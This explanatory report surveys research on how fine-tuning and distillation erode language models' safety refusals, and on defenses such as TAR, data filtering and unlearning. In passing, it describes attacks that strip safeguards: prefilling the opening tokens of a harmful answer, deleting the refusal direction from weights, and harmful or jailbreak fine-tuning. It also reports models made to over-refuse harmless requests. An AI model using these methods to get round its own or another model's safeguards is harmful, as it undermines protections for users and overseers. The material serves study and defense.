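| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% | 40.6–70.8% |
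| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% | – |

At baseline, Llama complied with 2 of the 288 requests (0.7%), though the true rate could be as high as about 2.5%. After LoRA training on instructions, even the safest of the nine versions complied with 98 requests (34.0%). The margin of error is about 5.5 points, so chance in the choice of requests can't explain the rise. After training on narrow tasks, Llama complied with 1 to 4 requests, which is no clear change from the baseline.

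Customer support conversations are probably more like Alpaca than like exam questions, because customers ask for many different things. The company should therefore expect its model to refuse substantially less often after fine-tuning if it uses similar settings. For sorting invoices into categories, the narrow-task column would be a better guide, although OLMo's result on GSM8K shows that this isn't guaranteed.

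The company needs to look at the final compliance rates as well as the increases. Ministral complied with 24.3% of the requests before any fine-tuning, which is more than Qwen3-32B did after any of its LoRA runs. Choosing a safer starting model could matter more than anything the company does during training.

The company can't predict its own model's rate from the table. The requests were in English and used no jailbreaks, and the company's data, prompt and settings will be different. It should fine-tune its chosen model with several random seeds, then test the original and the tuned versions on the same few hundred harmful requests, in the format its customers will use.

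## Why refusals are easily lost: theory and studies of model internals

Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and so can training on refusals. Researchers have offered five main explanations. Several could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow alignment | Safety training changed mainly the first few tokens of an answer | Damage appears in the opening tokens and within a few training steps |
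| Refusal direction | Training moves the internal signal that leads to refusal | The more the signal moves, the more refusals disappear |
| Thin wrapper | Refusal is a small addition on top of unchanged abilities | Hidden abilities return after very little training |
| Missing coverage and forgetting | Nothing in the training loss protects refusals | A few safety examples prevent or undo the damage |
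| Limited capacity | A small student can't hold the distinction between harmful and harmless requests | Smaller models lose more |

### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly teaches a model to begin its answer with a refusal. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base versions, which had no safety training. First they collected a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests. Then, at every position k in each answer, they gave both models the request and the answer so far, and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed:

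D_k = Σ_v p(v | x, y_<k)·log(p(v | x, y_<k) / b(v | x, y_<k))

Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and p and b are the chat and base models' probabilities for token v. This is the KL divergence from the first section, calculated separately at each position. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

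Changing the first words of its answer is enough to make a model look safe. The base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when its answer was made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer had the opposite effect on the chat model, which went on to give harmful content 42% of the time.

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety training has little reason to affect the model's behavior beyond the first few tokens of a response. People who write sample answers don't begin with bomb instructions and then refuse, and a model in reinforcement learning rarely produces such an answer for raters to penalize. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a theorem to the same effect, that the training signal stays concentrated on the early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The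 Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead argues that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they affect every later prediction, while the model only partly learns what to do at later tokens.

A simple example shows how a safeguard like this could fail suddenly. Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 95% of the time. The log-odds of refusal are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, which is the model's safety margin. If training lowers the log-odds by d, then

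refusal probability = 1/(1 + e^−(2.94 − d))

The refusal rate is 72% at a drift of 2 and 26% at a drift of 4. The second half of the drift lowers the rate by twice as much as the first, so a model that passes a safety test after light fine-tuning may be close to failing one.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can cause this drift quickly. Llama's chat version had learned to open helpful answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but examples in task datasets usually start with the answer itself. This mismatch produced unusually large updates on the first tokens. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 13.6% after 10 training steps on database queries, and was only 14.9% after more than 600. On a dataset of summaries, the rate was 22.1% after 10 steps and 25.5% at the end.

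Results in the paper's appendix complicate this explanation. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps kept ordinary fine-tuning at 3.3% harmful answers on the database queries and 3.8% on the summaries, without reducing task performance. Without this warm-up, a loss designed to protect the first five tokens also worked on the queries but failed on the summaries, where 23.1% of answers were harmful. With harmless data, the size of the first few updates may matter more than which tokens they affect. Gemma's safety training looked just as shallow as Llama's, yet its rate of harmful answers never rose above 3% on harmless data, possibly because its learning rate was a quarter of Llama's.

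Newer work also suggests that alignment need not be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, including between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the model's internal signal of harm gets clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. Reading this signal required interrupting the answer with the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Shallow alignment therefore describes how a model behaves after a bad start, and the model's internal activations may still carry a signal that the text is harmful.

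### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations after it had read 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and calculated

r = (mean activation for harmful requests) − (mean activation for harmless requests)

This difference is the refusal direction, and it helps cause refusals. Adding it to a model's activations made the model refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests.

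Training can rotate r even if the data never mention harm. Any change to the weights shifts the activations for both kinds of request, and the new direction is

r′ = r + (shift for harmful requests − shift for harmless requests)

If both kinds of request shift equally, r stays the same. But if r is (1, 0) and the two shifts differ by (−0.4, 0.8), then r′ is (0.6, 0.8). The two kinds of request are as far apart as before, but a later layer that still responds to the old direction receives only 60% of the signal.

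Budathoki and colleagues measured this in the students they distilled on harmless instructions. A cosine similarity of 1 means the direction didn't turn, and the gap is the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The table covers training in the chat template.

| Student | Cosine similarity to original | Change in gap | Rise on SORRY-Bench | Rise on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
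| Gemma-2-2B | 0.53 | −52% | 35.3 points | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75 | −9% | 4.1 points | 27.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.54 | −30% | 4.7 points | 13.1 points |

Training in the plain format, which did less damage in the usual tests, left the similarity at 0.97 or higher in all three students. Within a family, more rotation went with more lost refusals. This pattern did not hold across families, since the direction rotated equally far in Gemma and Qwen but Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose seven times as much. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the direction also drifts during ordinary instruction tuning in three other models, fastest in the early stages. Neither study shows that the rotation causes the loss of refusals.

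Other researchers have found that a single direction does not fully describe refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and found a distinct direction for each. Steering along any of them had similar effects, though, apparently because they share a common core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues, who separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained three models to have several refusal directions. Each model ended up with four to six that could, on their own, make it refuse more than a fifth of harmless prompts. Models may therefore depend on a single direction because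 of how developers usually train them.

### Models that recognize harm but don't refuse

A fine-tuned model might comply with harmful requests because it can no longer distinguish them from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested this on their 138 fine-tuned models. They trained simple classifiers on the original models' activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied those classifiers unchanged to the fine-tuned models' activations.

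The classifiers worked as well as before at the last token of the request in every model, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models where fine-tuning had weakened refusals, compared with 87% in models where refusals had survived.

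Two requests to a Llama model fine-tuned on Alpaca illustrate the change. They were scored on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. A request for tools that collect email addresses from websites scored 0.84 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, measured at the end of the request. Measured just before the answer, its score fell from 0.65 before fine-tuning to 0.01 after, and the fine-tuned model complied. For a request about stealing personal information, the score just before the answer was 0.97 before fine-tuning and 0.99 after, and the fine-tuned model refused.

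This is strong evidence against the simplest kind of forgetting. It also helps explain why Budathoki and colleagues found harmful and harmless prompts less separable after distillation, since they probably measured activations at the end of the template. But the classifiers were less accurate on requests from other sources. On those requests, the models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the original separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. Cao and colleagues also don't claim that the change before the answer causes compliance.

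Base models can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so finding this ability in a fine-tuned or distilled model doesn't show that its safety training survived. Refusal itself seems to form mostly in post-training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), the chat version of Gemma-2-9B refused 2% of harmless requests. Adding its own refusal direction raised that to 75%, while adding the base model's direction raised it only to 9%. The evidence from a much smaller Qwen model is less clear, because removing the base model's direction from the chat version cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%.

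Guo and colleagues at Indiana University tried to find where in the model refusal fails. They copied activations from a safety-trained Llama into its fine-tuned version, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer restored 97% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. This doesn't settle where refusal fails, because the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, so copying them would restore nearly any lost behavior. Their more informative finding is that after fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words grew more.

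### A thin wrapper over old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning rarely removes an ability. Instead, the model learns a small addition, a "wrapper", that changes how it uses the ability. In one experiment, small models learned to count one letter and were then fine-tuned to count another. In some of these models, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons brought back the original skill.

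The researchers also trained small models to write stories, then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. One version wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same as a control model never trained on stories with twists. But fine-tuning had not completely removed the ability. After 30 steps of retraining on twists, the fine-tuned model wrote them in 44% or 56% of its stories, depending on the learning rate used to suppress them, compared with 31% for the control.

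If safety training works the same way, refusal is a wrapper around harmful knowledge that remains in the model. This would explain why a model fine-tuned on cooking tips and trivia can start explaining how to rob a bank. However, the experiments didn't include safety-trained chat models, and higher learning rates sometimes damaged the original ability.

Refusals can also return quickly. Guo and colleagues brought harmful compliance back to 0% with only 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. They also cut one model's harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% without retraining by starting its answers with "I'm sorry". They conclude that fine-tuning had not erased the model's safety-related representations. But Qi and colleagues found that such openings had much the same effect on base models, which had no safety training to preserve.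 The 10-example repair is better evidence for the conclusion, although the multiple-choice tests Guo and colleagues used to check for side effects wouldn't show whether a model had begun refusing harmless requests.

Heavy fine-tuning can still cause a model to lose general knowledge. After Guo and colleagues trained all of Llama-3.1-8B's weights on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 69% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA, it fell only to 65%.

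### What a harmless loss leaves out

As the first section noted, the training loss has no term for safety. If all the training prompts are harmless, two models that behave identically on them have the same loss, even if one refuses every request for a bomb recipe and the other refuses none. Training can therefore remove refusals without increasing the loss.

Training on data without refusals may also weaken refusals of harmful requests, because the same weights handle both harmless and harmful requests. Suppose the log-odds of opening with a refusal are b for a harmless request and b + c for a harmful one, with b = −5 and c = 7.94. The model then refuses 0.7% of harmless requests and 95% of harmful ones. Refusing is always wrong in the training data, so training lowers b, and nothing in the data raises it again. If b falls by 2, refusals of harmless requests drop to 0.1%, a tiny improvement,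 while refusals of harmful requests drop to 72%.

In this example, the push on b from each training question equals the model's chance of refusing it. A harmless question that the model would refuse 90% of the time pushes b over 100 times as hard as an ordinary one. This fits the finding in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmless but dangerous-sounding questions do the most damage. It also explains why a few safety examples help so much, since they supply the missing penalty.

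Fine-tuning on school math or medical exam questions usually does little harm to refusals, even though those datasets also lack harmful requests, so missing coverage doesn't explain this result. The model may learn a new way of answering exam questions and keep its old behavior elsewhere, or it may have almost never refused such questions before fine-tuning.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of how harmless training reaches the weights that matter for safety. Even if the first updates avoid those weights, the curvature of the loss gradually steers later updates into them, and the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. At that rate, only 0.02% of the final damage would have occurred by step 25 of 200. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that weakened refusals, about 40% of the final rise in compliance had typically happened by then. These results don't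 refute the theorem, because it concerns a safety loss and not a compliance rate. But the theorem can't easily explain why refusals weakened so suddenly and early, which suggests that the first updates already affect them.

### Limited capacity

Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, borrow methods from statistical physics to model what a small student can inherit. Let R be the chance that a model answers an ordinary request and S the chance that it refuses a hazardous one. Then

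logit(R) + logit(S) = K

where logit(u) = ln(u/(1 − u)) and K measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of request. If R and S are both 95%, K is 5.89. Making the model more willing to answer everything, by 2 units of log-odds, raises R to 99.3% and lowers S to 72%, but K stays the same. A model can therefore lose refusals by becoming more willing to answer in general or by becoming worse at telling requests apart.

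Distillation changes the student's original K_0 to

K_new = K_0 + B(ordinary) − B(hazardous)

B(x) = 2·arctanh(m(x)·tanh γ)

where m(x) is the teacher's chance of answering minus its chance of refusing, and γ is how strongly the student follows the teacher. With γ = 0.5 and a teacher that makes the right choice 95% of the time, K rises by about 1.8.

The capacity limit appears when each student becomes the teacher of a smaller one. Each student starts with its teacher's discrimination reduced by a fraction a, and distillation restores some of the loss. If the students have no initial bias toward answering or refusing, K survives over many generations only if γ is greater than a. If the bias is strong enough, K's survival can also depend on how well the first teacher distinguished between requests.

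These results rest on strong assumptions. The model allows only two kinds of request and two kinds of response, so a careful explanation has to count as either an answer or a refusal. The multigeneration results assume that γ is small and that every generation shrinks by the same proportion. The link between size and a comes from a simplified network in which the discarded parts carry much of the distinction. If they carry little, a is close to zero and shrinking does almost no harm. Du and colleagues compared the trade-off between R and S with published data from a model run at different refusal thresholds, and K stayed near 3.5 as predicted. They didn't test the theory on distilled models.

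Existing distillation experiments fit the equations poorly. The equations imply that a teacher that usually refuses hazardous requests should make the student refuse them more, but Gemma-2-2B complied more after training on o1-mini's answers. They also imply that training on harmless prompts alone would leave S unchanged, which is not what happened with Dolly. Model size doesn't reliably predict safety either. Students with 1.5 billion parameters learned to refuse well in the EASE experiments, while the nine-billion-parameter Gemma lost much of its safety when fine-tuned on Dolly. Small models may lack the capacity for finer judgments, but they have enough to learn to refuse.

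### Where the explanations succeed and fail

Shallow alignment is a better explanation than missing coverage for why training on refusals sometimes reduces refusal. Zhang and colleagues' training prompts covered 14 kinds of harm, so missing coverage can't explain it. A boundary refusal often opens by discussing the subject, so a student that copies it may unlearn the stock opening its safety depended on without gaining the teacher's ability to stay safe after that opening. This is consistent with the improvement in Llama and Qwen when the researchers kept only simple refusals, but it doesn't explain why Gemma still became less safe. Repeating the token-by-token KL measurement on Gemma before and after distillation would show whether its openings had changed.

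Differences between model families are harder to explain, though a larger safety margin accounts for some of them. In König and colleagues' experiments with weakened teachers, compliance reached 33% in the Llama student (2% in its control) and 60% in the Qwen student (6% in its control). Both students moved by about 3.2 in log-odds, so Llama may have ended up safer mainly because it started with a larger margin. This is only suggestive, since the 2% is two answers out of 100 and Llama's shift was more abrupt.

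The same calculation gives a different result for the models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on instructions. Llama-3.1-8B started with a larger margin than Qwen3-8B but moved about twice as far (4.3 to 5.3 units, compared with 2.3 to 2.8). Llama's internal separation just before the answer also shrank more. But Gemma-3-12B's separation shrank nearly as much as Llama's, and its compliance reached only 24%, so this measurement can't predict how safe a different family will be, and none of the five explanations can yet either.

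Some dispositions pass through distillation while refusals fade, and the best explanation is which behaviors the training data contains examples of. Tang and Yen's science answers carried traces of the teacher's attitude to risk in their ordinary wording, so the students kept training on examples of it. A refusal normally appears only after a harmful request, so a dataset of harmless requests contains no refusals. Refusal also depends heavily on the opening tokens, whereas an attitude to risk can affect word choices throughout an answer.

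This isn't a strict rule. In experiments by König and colleagues, the student picked up the teacher's weakened refusal from harmless answers. Teacher and student were copies of the same model, and the subliminal-learning theorem gives a reason to expect transfer in that case. Dispositions aren't sturdier than refusals in general, either. When Tang and Yen gave their students safety fine-tuning that didn't cover such dilemmas, the students almost stopped avoiding harm.

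## Tests of methods meant to make safety last

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own support tickets usually wants the model to keep refusing harmful requests, so it can add safety data, choose gentler training settings and test the result. Someone who wants an open-weight model to write malware will do none of this. A method can therefore prevent accidental loss of safety behavior but fail completely against deliberate tampering.

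### Methods against accidental loss, side by side

*DataShield* (2026) divides the methods for preventing accidental loss of safety into two groups. Some freeze the model's weights, limit how they change or repair them afterward, while others change the training data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also uses methods from continual learning, which studies how to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones.

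Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, compared methods of both kinds. They trained the base version of Llama-3-8B for safety on 5,000 refusals and 5,000 ordinary answers, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of school mathematics. In some runs, they replaced a tenth of those examples with harmful requests and harmful answers. This table shows how often the resulting models gave harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts.

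| Method | Clean data | 10% harmful data | 10% harmful data, filtered by a guard model | Math accuracy, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.2% | 16.2% | 1.9% | 41.1% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.1% | 44.4% |
| Limit on change (LDIFS) | 1.0% | 4.1% | 1.1% | 18.0% |
| Repair afterward (Antidote) | 4.5% | 21.4% | 1.3% | 47.0% |
| Refusal teacher | 0.9% | 1.0% | – | 48.8% |

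After ordinary fine-tuning on clean math data, only 2.2% of answers were harmful, so no method had much to fix. This fits the finding that fine-tuning on narrow tasks usually does little damage to safety. The runs with harmful examples are a harder test, but they show what happens when bad data slips into a company's dataset, not how harmless data can damage safety.

### Mixing in safety examples

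The simplest method is to pair harmful requests with refusals, shuffle them into the task data and train as usual. In Ham and colleagues' contaminated runs, this cut harmful answers from 16.2% to 6.4%, and accuracy on the math task rose by about two points.

Adding safety examples worked less well on general instructions. When the researchers replaced the math problems with instructions from AlpacaEval and kept the 10% of harmful data, the model gave harmful answers to 33.0% of prompts if safety examples were included and 23.7% if they weren't. The paper reports no variation between runs for that dataset, so the increase may be due to chance. But safety examples also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo only partial protection against the effects of fine-tuning on Alpaca. This method alone may not be enough for a company with varied customer conversations.

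Who writes the refusals may also matter. In the experiments on teaching refusals, those the model wrote itself, as in *ThinkSafe* (2026), worked much better than those written by an outside teacher. Mixing self-written refusals into a task dataset would be worth trying, but Ham and colleagues' comparison doesn't test this.

Removing harmful examples worked better than trying to outweigh them. When a guard model filtered the data, ordinary fine-tuning produced 1.9% harmful answers, and the rate was 1.5% even when half the original data were harmful. This was an easy test of the guard model, though, because Ham and colleagues had tuned it on the dataset that the harmful examples came from. This kind of filter also can't prevent the damage from Alpaca or Dolly. Wang and colleagues at Northeastern University point out that harmless examples that weaken safety usually get past toxicity detectors.

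### Limiting what training can change

If safety depends mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, one could try to preserve it by letting training change everything except those tokens. Qi and colleagues' penalty on changes to the first five tokens, described in the previous section, worked on one harmless dataset but failed on another. Gradually raising the learning rate worked on both without reducing task performance, and it is easier to set up.

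The penalty would also be a weak defense against tampering. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang and colleagues cite an attack that bypasses defenses acting only on the first tokens.

LDIFS limits change throughout the model. It had the lowest rate of harmful answers among the methods that started from the safety-trained model, but its math accuracy was 18.0%, less than half that of ordinary fine-tuning. It probably kept the model safe largely by preventing it from learning. A company comparing such methods also needs to check the task score, because a safety-trained model that has barely changed will still look safe.

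### Fine-tuning with a refusal teacher

Ham and colleagues' own method starts from the base model and teaches it the task and the refusals together. It has three steps:

1. Train a copy of the base model to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones. An extra term in the loss pushes its activations for harmful prompts toward the refusal direction and its activations for harmless prompts away from it. This copy is the teacher.
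2. Run the teacher on the customer's data, and drop any example whose activations point too closely along the refusal direction.
3. Train the original base model on the remaining examples while it also learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on the safety examples.

The loss in the third step is

L = (1/N)·Σ_i w_i·L_i + a·D(p‖q)

where L_i is the cross-entropy loss on customer example i, N is the number of those examples, and w_i is 0 if the teacher flagged the example and 1 if it didn't. D(p‖q) is the forward KL divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities on the safety examples, and a sets its weight.

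The result was the best in the table for both safety and mathematics, but most of the benefit came from teaching the task and the refusals together, rather than from the teacher. On the contaminated data, training the base model on the task and 1,000 safety examples at once, with no teacher, reduced harmful answers to 2.0%. The usual order, training on ten times as much safety data first and then on the task, gave 16.2%. Adding only the filter to the simpler method lowered the rate to 0.6%, while adding only the distillation loss gave 2.2%. With both, the rate was 0.5% and math accuracy rose by about a point.

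However, a company would have to replace the released chat model with a base model, losing the chat training that developers such as Meta put a great deal of work into. The filter also makes mistakes on varied data. It wrongly rejected about 23% of the harmless AlpacaEval instructions, compared with 2% of the math problems. It might discard many of a computer security company's most useful examples.

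### Restoring safety afterward

Antidote edits the weights of a finished model to undo changes that made it less safe. In the table, its models kept most of their math skill but gave harmful answers more often than models with ordinary fine-tuning. Another table in the same paper lists a harmful-answer rate of 12.9%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, for what appears to be the same setup as the 21.4%. On general instructions, Antidote cut harmful answers from 23.7% to 8.7% but more than halved the quality score. It isn't reliable enough to use without checking the result.

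A short round of safety training may work better. Guo and colleagues at Indiana University needed as few as 10 safety examples. But the choice of data matters a lot, since safety fine-tuning made Tang and Yen's student models far more harmful. A company that used LoRA can also undo its fine-tuning, but it then loses the new skill.

### Testing again before release

None of these methods works every time, so a company should test the fine-tuned model before releasing it and decide in advance what result it will accept. Suppose the company can tolerate a harmful-compliance rate of 5%. A model at exactly that limit would comply with 20 of 400 test requests on average, and would have less than a 5% chance of complying with 12 or fewer. If the company sets 12 as the maximum for release, it will rarely approve a model that is over the limit.

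If the company trains several versions and picks the safest, it should test that version on a second set of requests, because some of its good score will be due to luck. It also needs to test harmless requests, because the version it picked may just be the one that refuses the most. Retesting doesn't reduce the model's skill, and it catches damage whatever the cause. But it doesn't stop people who tamper with models, since they have no reason to retest them.

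### Training a model to resist tampering

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts safeguards into five stages: curating the training data, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring after deployment. Only the first two stages change the model that an attacker downloads. Tamper-resistant training belongs to the second.

The best-known method is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. TAR repeatedly simulates a tampering attack during training, measures how harmful the model has become, and adjusts the original weights to make the simulated attack less effective. A second loss term protects the model's ordinary abilities.

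Defenses of this kind have done much better in their developers' tests than in outside tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside tests show the best methods withstanding several hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also gives a figure of several hundred steps for methods meant to make a model permanently forget dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left TAR out of their experiments in *Deep Ignorance* because it was expensive and delicate to train, and earlier tests had found that it damaged fluency and unrelated skills.

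### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built *TAMPERBENCH* to test models and defenses under the same conditions. It covers 21 open-weight models, most with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and nine kinds of tampering. Two use harmless data to represent accidental tampering, and the other seven are deliberate attacks.

For each attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test by no more than 10%. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

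Every model failed, with the most effective attack on each producing a score above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning, a form of harmful fine-tuning, was the most damaging attack, averaging 0.84, but ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.81 to 0.82. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across the deliberate attacks, too close to rank them usefully. In a smaller test, larger models did no better. After one type of harmful fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

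The chat versions of Qwen3 resisted tampering slightly better than the base versions, but in Llama 3 the base versions resisted better. After tampering, Llama's chat and base versions refused about equally often, but the chat versions wrote better answers to the harmful requests. This measure of resistance partly reflects a model's skill, so a weak model can look more resistant than it is.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses. With one of these defenses, CRL, average harmfulness after fine-tuning on harmless data was 0.26 instead of 0.35, but after deliberate attacks it was 0.85 with or without CRL. A developer might reasonably use CRL to limit accidental loss of safety, but it wouldn't help against criminals who fine-tune the model to be harmful.

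TAR reduced the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also lowered the model's score on the knowledge test from about 45% to about 18%, even before any tampering. Roughly 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most of it came from wrong answers.

The researchers also applied seven defenses to three models themselves, and none withstood the attacks. Two of the defenses cut the Llama models' knowledge scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the models still had average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70 after the attacks.

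Some defenses worked against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, a defense called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, no tuned defense brought any model below 0.82. The weak attack resembles an accident in which a few bad examples slip into a company's dataset, so these defenses may help with such accidents, though they weren't designed for that.

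### Attacks that need no training

TAR and similar defenses are designed to resist attackers who fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests them against two well-known attacks that don't use fine-tuning. One deletes the refusal direction from the model's weights, and the other is the prefilling attack described earlier.

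The tests covered TAR and SEAM. SEAM is a defense meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. This table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's compliance with harmful prompts from the BeaverTails set and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

| Defense | No attack | After deleting the refusal direction | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 85% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0% |
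| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47.4% |

SEAM made the model look safer but gave it little protection. TAR protected it better, but the model's score on the knowledge test fell by about 20 points. Prefilling had a much smaller effect, raising the undefended model's compliance from 13% to 20%.

These rates are a worst case because the researchers tried 96 variations of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. With the single variation that did best on a separate set of prompts, the rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. The researchers also judged the answers with HarmBench's own classifier, a type of judge that DeepSeek had found unreliable.

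TAR's results are inconsistent as well. On HarmBench, the TAR model complied with 29% of requests before any attack, compared with 7% for the undefended model. Its compliance after the edit is 33% in one table and 77% in another. In a separate BeaverTails experiment on the same Llama model, the rate after the edit was 83%, compared with 26% in the main test. TAR may help in some training runs, but a developer couldn't count on it.

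Kuo and colleagues then trained models to keep refusing after the edit. Combined with TAR, their method reduced compliance with harmful requests in that separate experiment from 99% to 67%. It also lowered compliance after harmful fine-tuning from 77% to 43%. A model that answers two-thirds of harmful requests still isn't safe. Used alone on a small Gemma model, the method also raised refusals of harmless instructions from 0% to 11%.

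Yong and colleagues reported in April 2026 that removing the safeguards from Kimi K2.5, a much larger Chinese open-weight model, cost about $500. That is too little to deter anyone with a serious plan, and altering a small model should usually cost less.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If attackers can always remove refusals, a developer could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by removing biology text that could help someone make a weapon from the pretraining data. A keyword search flagged documents with two or more suspicious terms, roughly 9% of the total, and a small classifier then reviewed them. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

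Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, filtering text about dangerous biology out of the data for some of them. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about that subject. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, over ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

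Filtering also protected against accidental loss of safety better than circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activations on dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 fine-tuning steps isn't many, since an attacker who can run a hundred can probably run more. They think good data may be harder for an attacker to get. The harmless stand-in dataset and tests they used reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

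Filtering also doesn't replace refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text with toxic content filtered out, and found that they weren't consistently better at resisting harmful fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. For example, filtering can hardly keep a model from knowing how to write a phishing email if the model knows how to write a convincing business email.

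Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered, the fraction was about 1/30.

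Filtering medical tokens out of a model's training data made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered models refused about twice as many new medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Models trained with whole documents filtered out did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that the models learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. If so, the method wouldn't work for harmful requests that use familiar words.

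### Distilling an unlearned model

Only a developer who trains a model from scratch can filter its pretraining data. For existing models, researchers have tried unlearning, which means further training to suppress particular knowledge, but a little fine-tuning usually brings the knowledge back.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that distillation can make the removal of a capability last. They began with small models that had learned both English and Korean, and tried to remove the Korean. As a best case, they also trained a model that had never seen Korean and used it to teach two students, the bilingual model and a model with random starting weights. Both students learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, but when the researchers then trained them on Korean, the bilingual student learned it much faster. Much of the Korean had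 remained in its weights even though its outputs had changed.

In the practical version, a developer replaces the ideal teacher with a model whose unwanted knowledge has been suppressed through unlearning, then distills that model into a fresh one. The student learns what appears in the teacher's outputs, so it picks up little of the suppressed knowledge. Refusals can disappear in distillation for much the same reason.

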